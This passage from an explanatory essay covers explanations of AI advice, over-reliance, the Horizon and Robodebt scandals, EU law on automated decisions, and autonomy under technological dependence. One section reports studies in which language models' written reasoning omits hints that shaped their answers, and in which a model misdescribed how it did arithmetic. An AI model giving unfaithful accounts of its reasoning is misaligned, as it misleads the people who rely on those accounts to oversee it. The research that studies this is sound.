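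Highlighting the path made no difference to over-reliance in small and medium mazes, but reduced it in the largest, which were 50 squares by 50. Written directions ("left, up, right") did not help, presumably because they were laborious to follow. When the path changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people saw this version.

Some invented timings show why the size of the maze matters. Suppose a large maze takes three minutes to solve, and tracing the AI's path takes 20 seconds. Someone who traces every path, and solves the maze only when the path crosses a wall, spends an average of

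20 + 0.2 × 180 = 56 seconds

on each maze, less than a third of the time needed to solve them all. If a small maze takes 10 seconds to solve and 8 seconds to trace, the average is 8 + 0.2 × 10 = 10 seconds, so the explanation saves nothing.

Fok argues that, in general, an explanation improves decisions to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. The paper lists 29 tests of explanations from earlier research. In the five where the explanation let people check the answer, people with AI did better than either did alone. Most of the other 24 explanations described how the AI had reached its answer. In 21 of these 24 tests, people with AI did not beat whichever did better alone. In the remaining three they did, but they also did so without the explanations.

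This condition fits the experiments better than any other, but the tally overstates the evidence. Fok decided which explanations allowed checking after the results were known. The five successes also all involved puzzles, or questions with definite answers, such as where Albert Einstein was born, which a reader can settle from one sentence in a trusted source. Even then, a check may be able to confirm an answer but not refute it. If the AI's path through a maze crosses a wall, its argument for that exit fails, but the exit could still be the right one.

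The loan officer is in a harder position, because no explanation can show whether an applicant will repay. But an explanation can give her some facts to check. If it lists a missed payment in March, she can check the bank statement and may find that the payment arrived on time. A confidence score of 80% alone gives her nothing to look up, though it may help her decide which cases deserve more of her time.

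### Experiments from 2026

Researchers have recently run experiments to find out why explanations make people more willing to defer. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, asked 200 people whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000. Participants could revise their answers after seeing the AI's, and about half also saw how different features of the car had influenced the AI's answer. The researchers had tampered with the data so that the AI was wrong half the time. On average, following the AI led each person to change about one right answer to a wrong one and to correct only 0.6 wrong answers.

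In a study by Matschak and colleagues, people who found the AI more transparent switched to its answers more often, whether those were right or wrong. They also considered the AI more competent and held it more responsible for the outcome, and people with either attitude gave up more of their own right answers. When the researchers adjusted for these attitudes, people who found the AI more transparent gave up fewer right answers. The researchers conclude that transparency helps people scrutinise advice but also encourages them to defer to it.

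This is plausible, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The researchers randomly assigned the explanations but not how transparent people found the AI, so people who already like AI may have rated it as both clearer and more competent. The correlation between receiving explanations and giving up right answers was only 0.105, which could easily arise by chance in a group of 200.

People may also rely on a system well without an explanation of each answer if they know where it fails. Fok mentions experienced photographers, who override a camera's automatic exposure in snow because they know that snow confuses it. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (explainable AI), Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary people can benefit from similar knowledge. They had 418 people in Britain rate an AI system's predictions about 15 pictures of skin lesions. All the participants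 saw the same kinds of explanation, including a reliability score and a heatmap, but received different introductions to the system. One group saw no examples of its predictions, while another saw examples and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could change the prediction greatly.

These two groups differed in how closely their ratings of individual predictions matched the AI's actual performance, but only in about half of the analyses. Their general trust in the system did not differ once the researchers accounted for people's prior attitudes. The paper describes the effect on individual ratings as reliable in its abstract but inconsistent in its discussion, and "inconsistent" seems fairer. People's ratings did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they did not learn which predictions were correct.

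Ventura and colleagues emphasize the cases people saw more than the introductions. The cases explained about 31% of the variation in the gap between people's trust in the predictions and the AI's performance, while the introductions explained about 3%. But some of this effect is arithmetic, because a person who rates every prediction at 70% will seem well calibrated if the AI happens to be right on 70% of their cases and badly calibrated if it is right on half. The ratings themselves depended much less on which cases people saw. The study measured only what people thought of the predictions, so it can't show whether a warning would stop them from following a wrong one.

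### Rudin's case for readable models

For high-stakes decisions, Rudin would use a readable model rather than explain a black box when the two perform equally well. For example, a machine-learning method applied to data on defendants in Florida produced a one-sentence rule that is about as accurate as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 pieces of information. The rule predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and for anyone with more than three.

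Short rules leave less room for clerical mistakes. If each of 130 entries on a form independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.99^130, or about 73%. A judge can also see what a short rule leaves out. COMPAS ignores how serious the current crime is, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this.

Rudin calls it a myth that readable models must be less accurate, at least for data that come as meaningful facts such as age, income and debts. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, different methods varied in performance by at most 1%. The team gained much more accuracy by reading the results, finding problems in the data and trying again. She accepts that readable models can take more expertise and computing power to build, and that some high-stakes task may need a black box, though she had not come across such a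 task by 2018.

Her argument is strong for credit scores, where the data are the right kind and someone can lose a home because of a mistake. She suggests that governments could ban a black box for certain decisions if an equally accurate readable model exists, or at least require its seller to report how well readable models perform. A lender could meet the reporting requirement fairly easily. The apartment experiments are weak evidence against her argument, because they tested people deciding single cases, while much of the benefit she describes goes to the people who build and check the model.

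The argument is weaker for pictures and language, where a single pixel or word means little by itself. Buijsman makes a related point in reply to the philosopher Scott Robbins, who argued that explainable AI is redundant because anyone who can judge whether a system's reasons are good could write those reasons into an ordinary program instead. Buijsman answers that people can recognise a cat, or a good driver, without being able to write down rules for doing so. That is why programmers turned to machine learning, and why a readable model may not exist for such tasks. Rudin thinks researchers can build some readability into image-recognition systems without losing accuracy. But nobody has built a model that users can read and that answers questions as well as a modern chatbot, and recent progress on reading individual neurons has not changed this.

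### What an AI system writes about its own reasoning

Chatbots can explain their answers in ordinary language, and many write out their reasoning before answering. Such an account is *faithful* if it describes what produced the answer. Researchers often test this by introducing something that influences the answer and checking whether the account mentions it. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models sample questions in which the correct option was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions and justified their choices without mentioning the pattern.

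Models that reason at length before answering also omit some of what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured one answer. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures may not apply to current systems.

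A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), seems to be more revealing when the model needs it to reach the answer. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), the evaluation group METR gave models hints complicated enough that they had to work through them step by step, and the models almost always wrote that work down. A short justification that a model writes after answering did not help produce the answer, so there is less reason to expect it to be faithful.

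An explanation can be useful even if it is unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes how the system reached its answer. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers asked a Claude model how it had added 36 and 59. Its explanation described carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers examined the model's internal workings and found that it had estimated the rough size of the total along one path and worked out the last digit along another. The explanation was false, but anyone who followed it would get 95 and could confirm the answer. Fok argues more generally that, for a single decision, whether an explanation is faithful matters less than whether it helps a person check the result.

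Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know *why* a system gave its answer. If an AI system says it recommended refusing a loan because the applicant's income is irregular, the loan officer can confirm from the bank statements that the income is irregular, but not that this was the reason. If the real reason was the applicant's neighbourhood, the explanation would still pass every check the officer could make, and the applicant would spend her time arguing about her income.

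## Being judged by a system one cannot question

A loan applicant did not choose the bank's system and, unlike many users, cannot simply stop using it. She also sees only her own result, so she cannot test other applications to find out what changes the score. If the system wrongly rejects her, she may lose a home, which is a greater harm than the bank's loss of one customer.

Cheon (2025) argues in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* that a loan officer needs explanations to stay in charge of the decision, and that an applicant needs them to have good reason to trust it. The duty to explain can give way to other aims, such as accuracy in diagnosing disease or speed in an emergency, but only if the people affected accept the trade-off. Banks rarely ask applicants whether they would give up an explanation for a more accurate score, so this condition is hard to meet. An applicant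 whom the system has misjudged needs a way to object to the decision more than she needs reasons to trust it.

*Contestability* is a person's practical ability to challenge a decision made about them and have it corrected. A formal right of appeal may not be enough, because it is of little use to people who do not know that a computer was involved, cannot get its records or cannot afford an expert to read them. Official inquiries in Britain and Australia have examined what happened to people in this position.

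### The Horizon prosecutions

In 1999 the Post Office, which the British state owns, began installing an accounting system called Horizon in its branches. The technology company Fujitsu maintained it. Sub-postmasters, who run most branches as self-employed contractors, entered each sale and payment, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch ought to have. If they counted less than that, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office generally expected them to pay the difference.

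A High Court judgment from 2019 describes a shortfall that existed only in the software. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in Dalmellington, Scotland, tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen did not respond properly, so she pressed the button again, and the Horizon software ended up recording the transfer four times. According to its accounts, the smaller branch had received £32,000, so £24,000 seemed to be missing. A sub-postmaster faced with a fault like this could recount the cash but could not see the records that would have shown the cause.

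The Post Office was the supposed victim of these losses, and it also investigated them and brought many of the prosecutions. In 2010 a jury convicted Seema Misra of stealing about £74,000 from her branch in Surrey. She was pregnant when the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison. Her lawyers had repeatedly asked for more of Horizon's data than the Post Office gave them. Lee Castleton, who had no lawyer at his trial, lost a civil case in 2007 over a shortfall of about £26,000, and the court ordered him to pay about £321,000 in costs.

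Solicitors Journal's *Post Office scandal exposes flaws in computer evidence law* reports evidence that the Post Office knew of bugs in its Horizon system that sub-postmasters could not have seen, and did not tell the people it was prosecuting about them. The Post Office won more than 700 convictions between 2000 and 2015. Other prosecutors also used Horizon's figures, and The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* puts the total at around 1,000 people. The Court of Appeal began quashing the convictions in 2021, and in 2024 Parliament passed an Act to quash most of the rest.

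Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who leads the public inquiry, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. He found that people at the Post Office knew, or should have known, that Horizon could be wrong, but maintained that its data were accurate. *Post Office Horizon Inquiry Volume 1 Rapid Read* (2025) describes people who were held responsible for small sums and others who were wrongly imprisoned, and calls the ordeal "disastrous". The Independent reported that at least 59 people contemplated suicide, and Williams saw a "real possibility" that 13 had killed themselves because of what happened to them.

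That volume covers the harm people suffered and their compensation. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reported that the rest could not appear before September 2026, and that police were waiting for it before recommending criminal charges. By the end of that month, more than 14,000 people had received about £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*.

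### The presumption that computers work

For most of the 1980s and 1990s, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required prosecutors in England and Wales who wanted to use a computer's output as evidence to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997, and Parliament repealed the section in 1999. Courts went back to a common-law presumption, which the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) describes as presuming that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary.

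Solicitors Journal reports that the Post Office had argued for the change. It also reports the barrister Paul Marshall's view that the Law Commission made a "colossal" error by assuming that operators can see most computer errors and cause most of them. The Dalmellington fault fits neither assumption well. The sub-postmaster pressed the button too many times, but only because the screen was misleading and did not show that Horizon had recorded the transfer again.

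Under the presumption, defendants needed some evidence of a fault before the prosecution had to prove anything about Horizon, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held that evidence. A defendant who asked for it could expect to be told that she had shown no reason to doubt the system.

It is less clear how much the rule contributed to the convictions. According to Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a post on a journalist's website, nobody seems to have quoted the presumption in any case against a sub-postmaster. The rule may still have shaped what lawyers thought they had to prove. But the old law did not protect defendants much either. An expert witness who commented on the post recalled a famous case in which a Marks & Spencer store detective vouched for the computer. The Post Office's silence about known bugs would have made the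 trials unfair under either rule.

The presumption was still in place in March 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti asked the House of Lords to abolish it. Her amendment, printed in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), would have let courts accept computer evidence only if nobody challenged it, nobody reasonably could, or the court was satisfied that it was reliable. The minister had pointed out in meetings that computers are everywhere. This is a fair concern, because a trial could stall if the prosecution had to prove that every phone and cash register worked. Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, replied that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts have not ground to a halt.

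The minister preferred to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure, and Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment. Arbuthnot accepted this but complained that it left the presumption in place. According to Parallel Parliament, Baroness Kidron asked how someone facing a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system. New rules will achieve little unless they give people the records they need to challenge a computer. In the same debate, Lord Beamish said the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, a faulty accounting program that some branches used before Horizon.

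Evidence from AI will probably be harder to contest. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposes a separate term for evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's shortfalls, to distinguish it from digital recordings of what people did, such as security-camera footage. It also distinguishes complex machine-learning systems from software that follows fixed rules. Both distinctions seem useful. Fujitsu's engineers could trace a duplicate transfer in Horizon's records, but a defendant challenging a machine-learning model may find no duplicate entry or faulty line of code. Baroness Hamwee, who served on a Lords committee that examined such technology in 2022, told the House that she had often wondered then how it would feel to go to prison on evidence that nobody could explain, and that "we now know how people felt and feel", according to Parallel Parliament.

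### Robodebt and the average fortnight

Unlike Horizon, which had bugs, the Australian scheme known as Robodebt worked as its designers intended. The government used it between 2015 and 2019 to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. Benefits depended on a person's earnings in each fortnight, but the tax office's records usually showed only total earnings over a longer period, often a whole year. If those records did not match what someone had reported, and the person did not supply better figures, the system spread the recorded income evenly over the period.

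Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the second half. She really earned A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. The system divides her income by the 26 fortnights in the year:

A$26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

It therefore treats her as earning A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those in which she had no work. The real benefit rules were complicated, so suppose that the benefit is A$600 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$200. With no income, she was entitled to the full A$600. On an income of A$1,000 she would have been entitled to

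A$600 − 0.5 × (A$1,000 − A$200) = A$200

The system calculates that she was overpaid A$400 in each of 13 fortnights and bills her for A$5,200, although she owes nothing. Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but it tends to fail for casual and seasonal workers and for anyone who claims benefits because a job has ended.

In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people under the Robodebt scheme, and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that its method of calculating debts was unlawful. Robodebt also reversed the usual burden of proof by making people disprove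 the debts themselves, sometimes with payslips from jobs they had left years earlier. Officials had previously asked employers for pay records in many cases.

Some people appealed and won. From 2017, members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal ruled that an average income could not by itself prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish rulings at this level. The government could have obtained a public decision by appealing, but it did not, and it went on averaging other people's incomes. It conceded the point in November 2019, in a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, whose tax refund it had taken to pay such a debt.

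Neither Horizon nor Robodebt used machine learning. Robodebt's central calculation was a simple division by 26, and an engineer with the right records could have found Horizon's faults. Institutions made these systems hard to challenge. They withheld the records in Horizon's case, ignored the tribunal in Robodebt's, and made people prove their innocence in both. Simpler or more readable software would not have fixed that. Machine learning could make it worse, because an institution that behaved the same way could truthfully say it did not know why its system had reached a result.

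### Planning ahead and speaking up

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argued in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that an institution that makes decisions about people owes them an explanation of those decisions. She based this on people's interest in *informed self-advocacy*, roughly the ability to represent their interests and values to those in charge and to pursue them within the institution's rules. People cannot do this without knowing the rules and how the institution applies them.

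Explanations help people both before and after a decision. Someone who knows that a lender counts debts above 40% of income against applicants can pay off a credit card before she applies. If the lender still refuses her, she can check whether it got her debts right, or argue that the rule is unfair to people like her. If the Australian woman had learned from the letter that the system treated her income as constant all year, she could have defended herself in one sentence by pointing out that she had no work after June.

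Applicants need an account of the rule and of the facts to which the institution applied it. Vredenburgh is not asking for source code, which would help few of them. Even a good account may not show an applicant anything she can change, for instance if the lender counts how long she has lived in the country. It can still help her speak up, since she and others in her position may have a case for changing the rule.

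Lenders may worry that applicants who know the scoring rules will game them. How serious this is depends on the rule. Paying off a debt makes an applicant a safer borrower, so a lender loses little by disclosing that it rewards this. Moving the debt to a relative's account for a week only makes the applicant look safer. A lender whose score responds to that has a reason to keep the rule secret, but it also has a reason to find a better score.

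### Justifications and appeals

Another response is that people need good reasons for a decision more than they need to know what caused it. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) starts from a distinction in the philosophy of action between *motivating* reasons, which move someone to act, and *normative* reasons, which count in favour of the act. Suppose a manager hires a friend's daughter out of loyalty, and she also happens to be the best candidate. Loyalty is the manager's motivating reason, but the daughter's qualifications are a normative reason that justifies hiring her.

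Babic and colleagues argue that an effective explanation of an AI system's decision must give motivating reasons, which the programs that approximate black boxes cannot supply. A justification, they say, needs only normative reasons, which are available. They conclude that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

Asking for a justification would have helped a great deal in both scandals. If a court had made the Post Office show that money was really missing, a figure on Horizon's screen would not have been enough. The Australian government had no answer to the same demand, because average income is not evidence of what someone earned in a particular fortnight.

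But a bank can justify each of its refusals and still be unfair. Suppose it could reasonably refuse all applicants whose debts exceed 40% of their income, but refuses only the ones who live in one district. Each person it refuses is a real risk, so the unfairness appears only when someone compares the people refused with similar applicants from other districts. A regulator can make that comparison without an explanation of the model, but a single applicant cannot, and she has no reason to suspect anything if she hears only the justification.

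An appeal can also work without an explanation if the reviewer starts again from the facts. The Australian woman needed an official to add up her earnings for each fortnight from her payslips and cancel the debt, and the official could have done this without knowing anything about averaging. Even a perfect explanation of the averaging would not have helped her if nobody had the power to cancel the debt.

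Appeals are weak because most people do not make them. If 1,000 people receive a wrong demand and 50 appeal, all 50 can win and the other 950 may still pay. People are more likely to appeal if they can see what went wrong, so explanations affect how many mistakes an appeal system catches. Someone also has to learn from the successful appeals, which the Australian government avoided doing for more than two years. An independent reviewer who can change both the result and the rule behind it probably does more to correct mistakes than an explanation does. Vredenburgh's other concern is that people need to know the rule in advance in order to plan, and neither an appeal nor a justification helps much with that.

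### What the law provides

European law provides for both explanation and human review. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 in principle forbids organisations to make decisions about people solely by automated means if the decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions when a decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or on consent must let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision. Under Article 15, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

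A bank might escape Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having an employee look at each result. The experiments on explanations and advice suggest that such an employee may often go along with the system. The EU's Court of Justice made this escape harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it her score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in general terms, but kept the details secret and argued that the bank had made the decision. The bank did not know how SCHUFA calculated scores, so it could not have fully explained the score either. The court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it.

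In February 2025 the court said more about what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that Dun & Bradstreet had actually applied to her data. It might be enough to tell her to what extent different data would have led to a different result, but a complex formula would not be enough. The first option is close to the counterfactual explanations that computer scientists have proposed. If a company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

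Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. It covers decisions based on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess creditworthiness. If such a decision significantly affects someone in a way that she thinks harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where EU law does not already provide the same one, and it does not include an appeal.

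It would probably not have helped anyone with a Robodebt either. The Act's definition of AI is not meant to cover programs that only carry out rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's averaging was such a rule. Article 22 of the GDPR is broader in this respect because it covers automated decisions however simple the program.

Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but in May EU lawmakers agreed to postpone the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027. The postponed rules seem to include those that determine which systems count as high-risk. If so, Article 86 will cover few decisions until then. The European Commission also proposed in November 2025 to reword Article 22 of the GDPR so that a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the decision.

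The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, covers any assessment of a borrower that *involves* automated processing of personal data. Borrowers can ask the lender for a clear explanation, give their own view and have a person review both the assessment and the decision. The directive does not cover mortgages.

Britain, by contrast, has loosened its rules on when organisations may automate decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Britain's version of Article 22, with effect from February 2026. Organisations can now automate significant decisions in many more circumstances, although strict limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. They must still tell people about such decisions, and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if no person was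 meaningfully involved in it, so having an employee merely approve every score should not be enough to avoid these duties. The Court of Justice's rulings on SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet do not bind British courts, but the courts may take them into account.

### What a refused applicant can obtain

In the EU, an applicant for an ordinary consumer loan who suspects that an automated score counted against her can now expect roughly the following:

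| What she asks for | What she can obtain |
|---|---|
| Her data | A copy from the lender and the credit agency, and the correction of mistakes |
| The reasons | An intelligible account of how her data led to the result |
| A second look | A review by a person, who must let her give her side |
| The full formula | Usually nothing, though a court or regulator can inspect it |
| The loan | Nothing, unless the review goes her way |

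If the lender counted a payment as missed when her bank statement shows she made it on time, these rights may well be enough. She can find the mistake, have it corrected and ask for a new decision. They work less well if the data are right but the rule is unfair, because she sees only her own case. The process can also be slow. Under the GDPR, an organisation normally has a month to answer a request, and up to three if the request is complex. By then, someone trying to buy a home may have lost it to another buyer.

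The value of the second look depends on the reviewer. A loan officer who has the same score and no other information will probably reach the same decision. The applicant has a better chance if she can bring something the system did not have, such as a new employment contract, and if the officer has the time and authority to overrule the score.

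## What dependence does to agency and autonomy

A refused loan applicant at least knows that she has lost something. People who choose to use a system may not notice what it costs them. A driver who follows satellite navigation every day reaches her destinations easily, but over the years she may forget how to find her own way, feel less in charge of her journeys, or drift into going wherever the app suggests. These losses are easy to run together, but each concerns something different:

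| | Meaning | How satnav can increase it | How satnav can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | The capacity to act and bring about effects on purpose | She can reach any address in a strange city | She is stranded if her phone dies |
| Sense of agency | The feeling of being the one who brings those effects about | She arrives without a wrong turn and feels competent | She feels that she is obeying instructions |
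| Skill | What she can do without the system | She learns a good route by driving it | She stops noticing landmarks |
| Autonomy | Governing one's life by reasons and values that are one's own | She takes a job she had avoided for fear of getting lost | She eats at whichever restaurant paid to appear first |

The driver who takes the job may gain autonomy while her sense of direction gets worse. The driver who eats at the sponsored restaurant gets there as efficiently as ever, so her agency and skill have not changed, but someone else's interests have partly determined where she has dinner.

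Some evidence suggests that dependence erodes skill. Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (2020), and those who had used GPS more had worse spatial memory when they had to navigate without it. Dahmani and Bohbot retested 13 of the drivers three years later, and those who had used GPS most since the first test had declined the most, although 13 people are too few to establish much.

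*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversations with the chatbot Claude, does not count every loss of skill as disempowerment. It gives the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but gains GPS. The study does not consider this person disempowered, because people don't need that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values.

### Tools as part of the mind

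Some philosophers think that the right kind of dependence makes a tool part of the person who uses it. Andy Clark and David Chalmers begin *The Extended Mind* (1998) with Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees takes about a second in the head and about 0.3 seconds on the screen, including the time to choose which button to press. Good players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if people would call a process thinking when it happened in the head, they should also call it thinking when part of it happens on a screen.

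Clark and Chalmers extend their argument from thinking to beliefs in their best-known example. Inga wants to see an exhibition, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries, so he looks up the address and goes too. Clark and Chalmers hold that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as Inga did before she searched her memory. If so, taking away Otto's notebook would be more like injuring him than removing a convenience, and he couldn't be criticized for failing to remember the address without it.

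Clark and Chalmers think a resource can belong to someone's mind if it is reliably there when needed. One objection is that Otto could lose his notebook. They reply that people also temporarily lose the use of their brains when they sleep or get drunk.

"The Extended Mind" lists features that make the notebook a good candidate for being part of Otto's mind: he always has it, consults it easily, accepts what it says automatically, and wrote the entries himself because he had already accepted them. The paper presents the last feature as less clearly necessary, but it matters a great deal for autonomy. If an advertiser rewrote the notebook every night, Otto would find it just as easy to use, but it would no longer contain his own conclusions. A chatbot can be as available as the notebook, and many people accept its answers almost as readily, but most of those answers are not conclusions they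 had already reached.

Clark has since acknowledged that the original account does not fit some technology well. *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* (White, Clark and colleagues, 2025) discusses homes and classrooms full of devices that learn about people in the background. Nobody deliberately consults these devices, so conditions written for a notebook describe them poorly.

Clark remains optimistic about AI. In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), he argues that it is basic human nature to build thinking systems out of brains and tools, and that this should change how people see both the threats and the promises of AI. Evidence from Go offers some support for his optimism. Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021 and reported in 2023 that players began to make better and more original decisions after AI programs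 surpassed them. The players had to compete without the AI, so they had a strong reason to learn from it instead of just copying its moves.

Nguyen agrees that relying on things without questioning them can expand a person's agency. However, in an essay for the New Statesman he doubts that "extending the mind" describes relying on complex technology that somebody else controls. Google keeps changing how its search engine ranks results, so people who trust the rankings have partly handed control of their attention to a process that can change without their knowing. He prefers to call this outsourcing agency.

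Nguyen thinks a fitness tracker can change what its user cares about. Someone buys a Fitbit because she wants to be healthy, a broad aim that might include sleeping well or playing with her children. The Fitbit counts steps, and after a few months she cares about steps. Her agency may have grown, since she walks more than she ever did before. But the manufacturer has helped decide what "healthy" means to her, and she may never have considered whether she agrees.

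### The argument from reasons

The worry about autonomy can be put as an argument:

1. People act autonomously only when they act on reasons that they can assess.
2. An opaque system gives people a conclusion without reasons that they can assess.
3. Someone who acts on the conclusion is therefore not acting on reasons that they can assess.
4. So acting on the conclusions of opaque systems reduces people's autonomy.

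Few people would say that a patient who takes an antibiotic on her doctor's advice has given up governing her own life. She can't assess the pharmacology, but like Hardwig's layperson she has good reasons to rely on the expert. If such reasons are enough for autonomy, people can also act autonomously on the conclusions of an opaque system with a good record. Otherwise, hardly anyone in a modern society is autonomous.

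The doctor's authority still carries a risk because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, doctors control both the treatments patients can get and much of what patients understand about their own health. If a surgeon recommends an operation without mentioning that the alternative is less effective but also less disabling, the surgeon has made a choice that belonged to the patient. This is partly why medical ethics requires informed consent.

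A map also gives conclusions without reasons. A walker cannot check the survey that put a bridge at a certain point on a river, but she chooses where to go, and she will discover any mistake when she gets there. The map helps her achieve her purposes without changing them. Satnav is similar as long as the driver chooses the destination, although it is designed to find the fastest route and she may prefer another.

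A life decision is different. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether to take a better-paid job in a city far from her ageing father. The chatbot may know more than she does about rents and salaries there, and she can use that information in deciding. But nobody has a track record of correctly deciding how much a particular woman should value time with her father, so she lacks the kind of reason the patient had for following her doctor. If she accepts the chatbot's verdict anyway, she has let it settle a question about her own values.

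The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives another reason for treating this case differently. He thought that people should generally follow an authority if doing so helps them act on the reasons that already apply to them, except when deciding for themselves is more important than deciding correctly. Choosing a spouse or a career is a plausible example. Even if a chatbot could predict which job would make the woman happier, it would not follow that she should let it choose.

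The chatbot could help her without giving a verdict. It might point out that her father could visit, or ask how she would feel if he fell ill. She can judge these considerations for herself without knowing how the chatbot produced them. So an opaque system such as a chatbot can supply reasons that people can assess. But she can only assess the considerations it mentions, and may not notice what it has left out.

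The argument therefore fails as a general claim about opaque systems. A narrower and more convincing claim is that people lose autonomy when they adopt someone else's verdict on a question about their own values. This loss depends little on opacity. Even if the woman could read every neuron in the model, or if the verdict came from a bossy friend, it would still not be her own. Opacity mainly makes it harder for her to discover that somebody has biased the advice.

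### Decisions about other people

Opacity matters more to the people subject to a system's decisions, who don't choose whether to accept its conclusions. Bram Vaassen argues in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy* (2022) that opaque algorithms can prevent people from shaping their lives according to their own goals. Like Vredenburgh, he thinks people need to know what led to the decisions that affect them. Suppose several employers use the same hiring software, and it rejects a man every time because of a gap in his employment history. Unless someone tells him the reason, he may spend a year trying to fix a problem that didn't cause the rejections.

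This objection would apply even if the software were accurate and fair to every group. It would also apply to human recruiters, who often send rejections without reasons. But recruiters have different preferences, so a man whom one rejects may do well with another. He has fewer such chances when many employers use the same software.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher uses *algocracy* to mean government that relies on algorithms to collect and analyse information and to make or guide decisions. He argues that a legitimate way of making public decisions must allow citizens to take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms limits both. The threat is hard to deal with because the algorithms may produce better policies, so citizens who resist them may have to accept worse results. Danaher doubts that oversight or better technology for following the algorithms'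 reasoning will fully solve the problem.

Voters already accept many decisions they don't understand, such as those on interest rates. But a parliament can summon a central banker, demand reasons and change the bank's mandate. An algorithm's threat to legitimacy, in Danaher's sense, probably depends on whether officials can still answer for it in this way. A government can also fail to answer for a simple algorithm, as Australia's did with Robodebt, whose arithmetic officials could easily have explained.

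### The feeling of control

The feeling of control is an imperfect guide to how much control a person has. Psychologists measure this feeling by asking people about it and by using a method that Patrick Haggard, Sam Clark and Jeri Kalogeras introduced in 2002. Participants pressed a key, heard a tone a quarter of a second later, and judged the time of each. They judged the two events to be closer together than they were. When a magnetic pulse to the brain made the finger twitch instead, participants judged the twitch and the tone to be further apart. Many researchers take the shrinking of the perceived gap, called *intentional binding*, as a sign that a person feels responsible for the effect.

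Bruno Berberian and colleagues applied this to automation in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control* (2012). People steered a simulated aircraft around obstacles with four levels of help from a computer. As the computer took over more of the task, they reported less control, and the binding weakened too. In another 2012 experiment, by David Coyle and colleagues, a computer pulled the mouse pointer towards its target. This reduced people's sense of agency only when the computer helped a lot.

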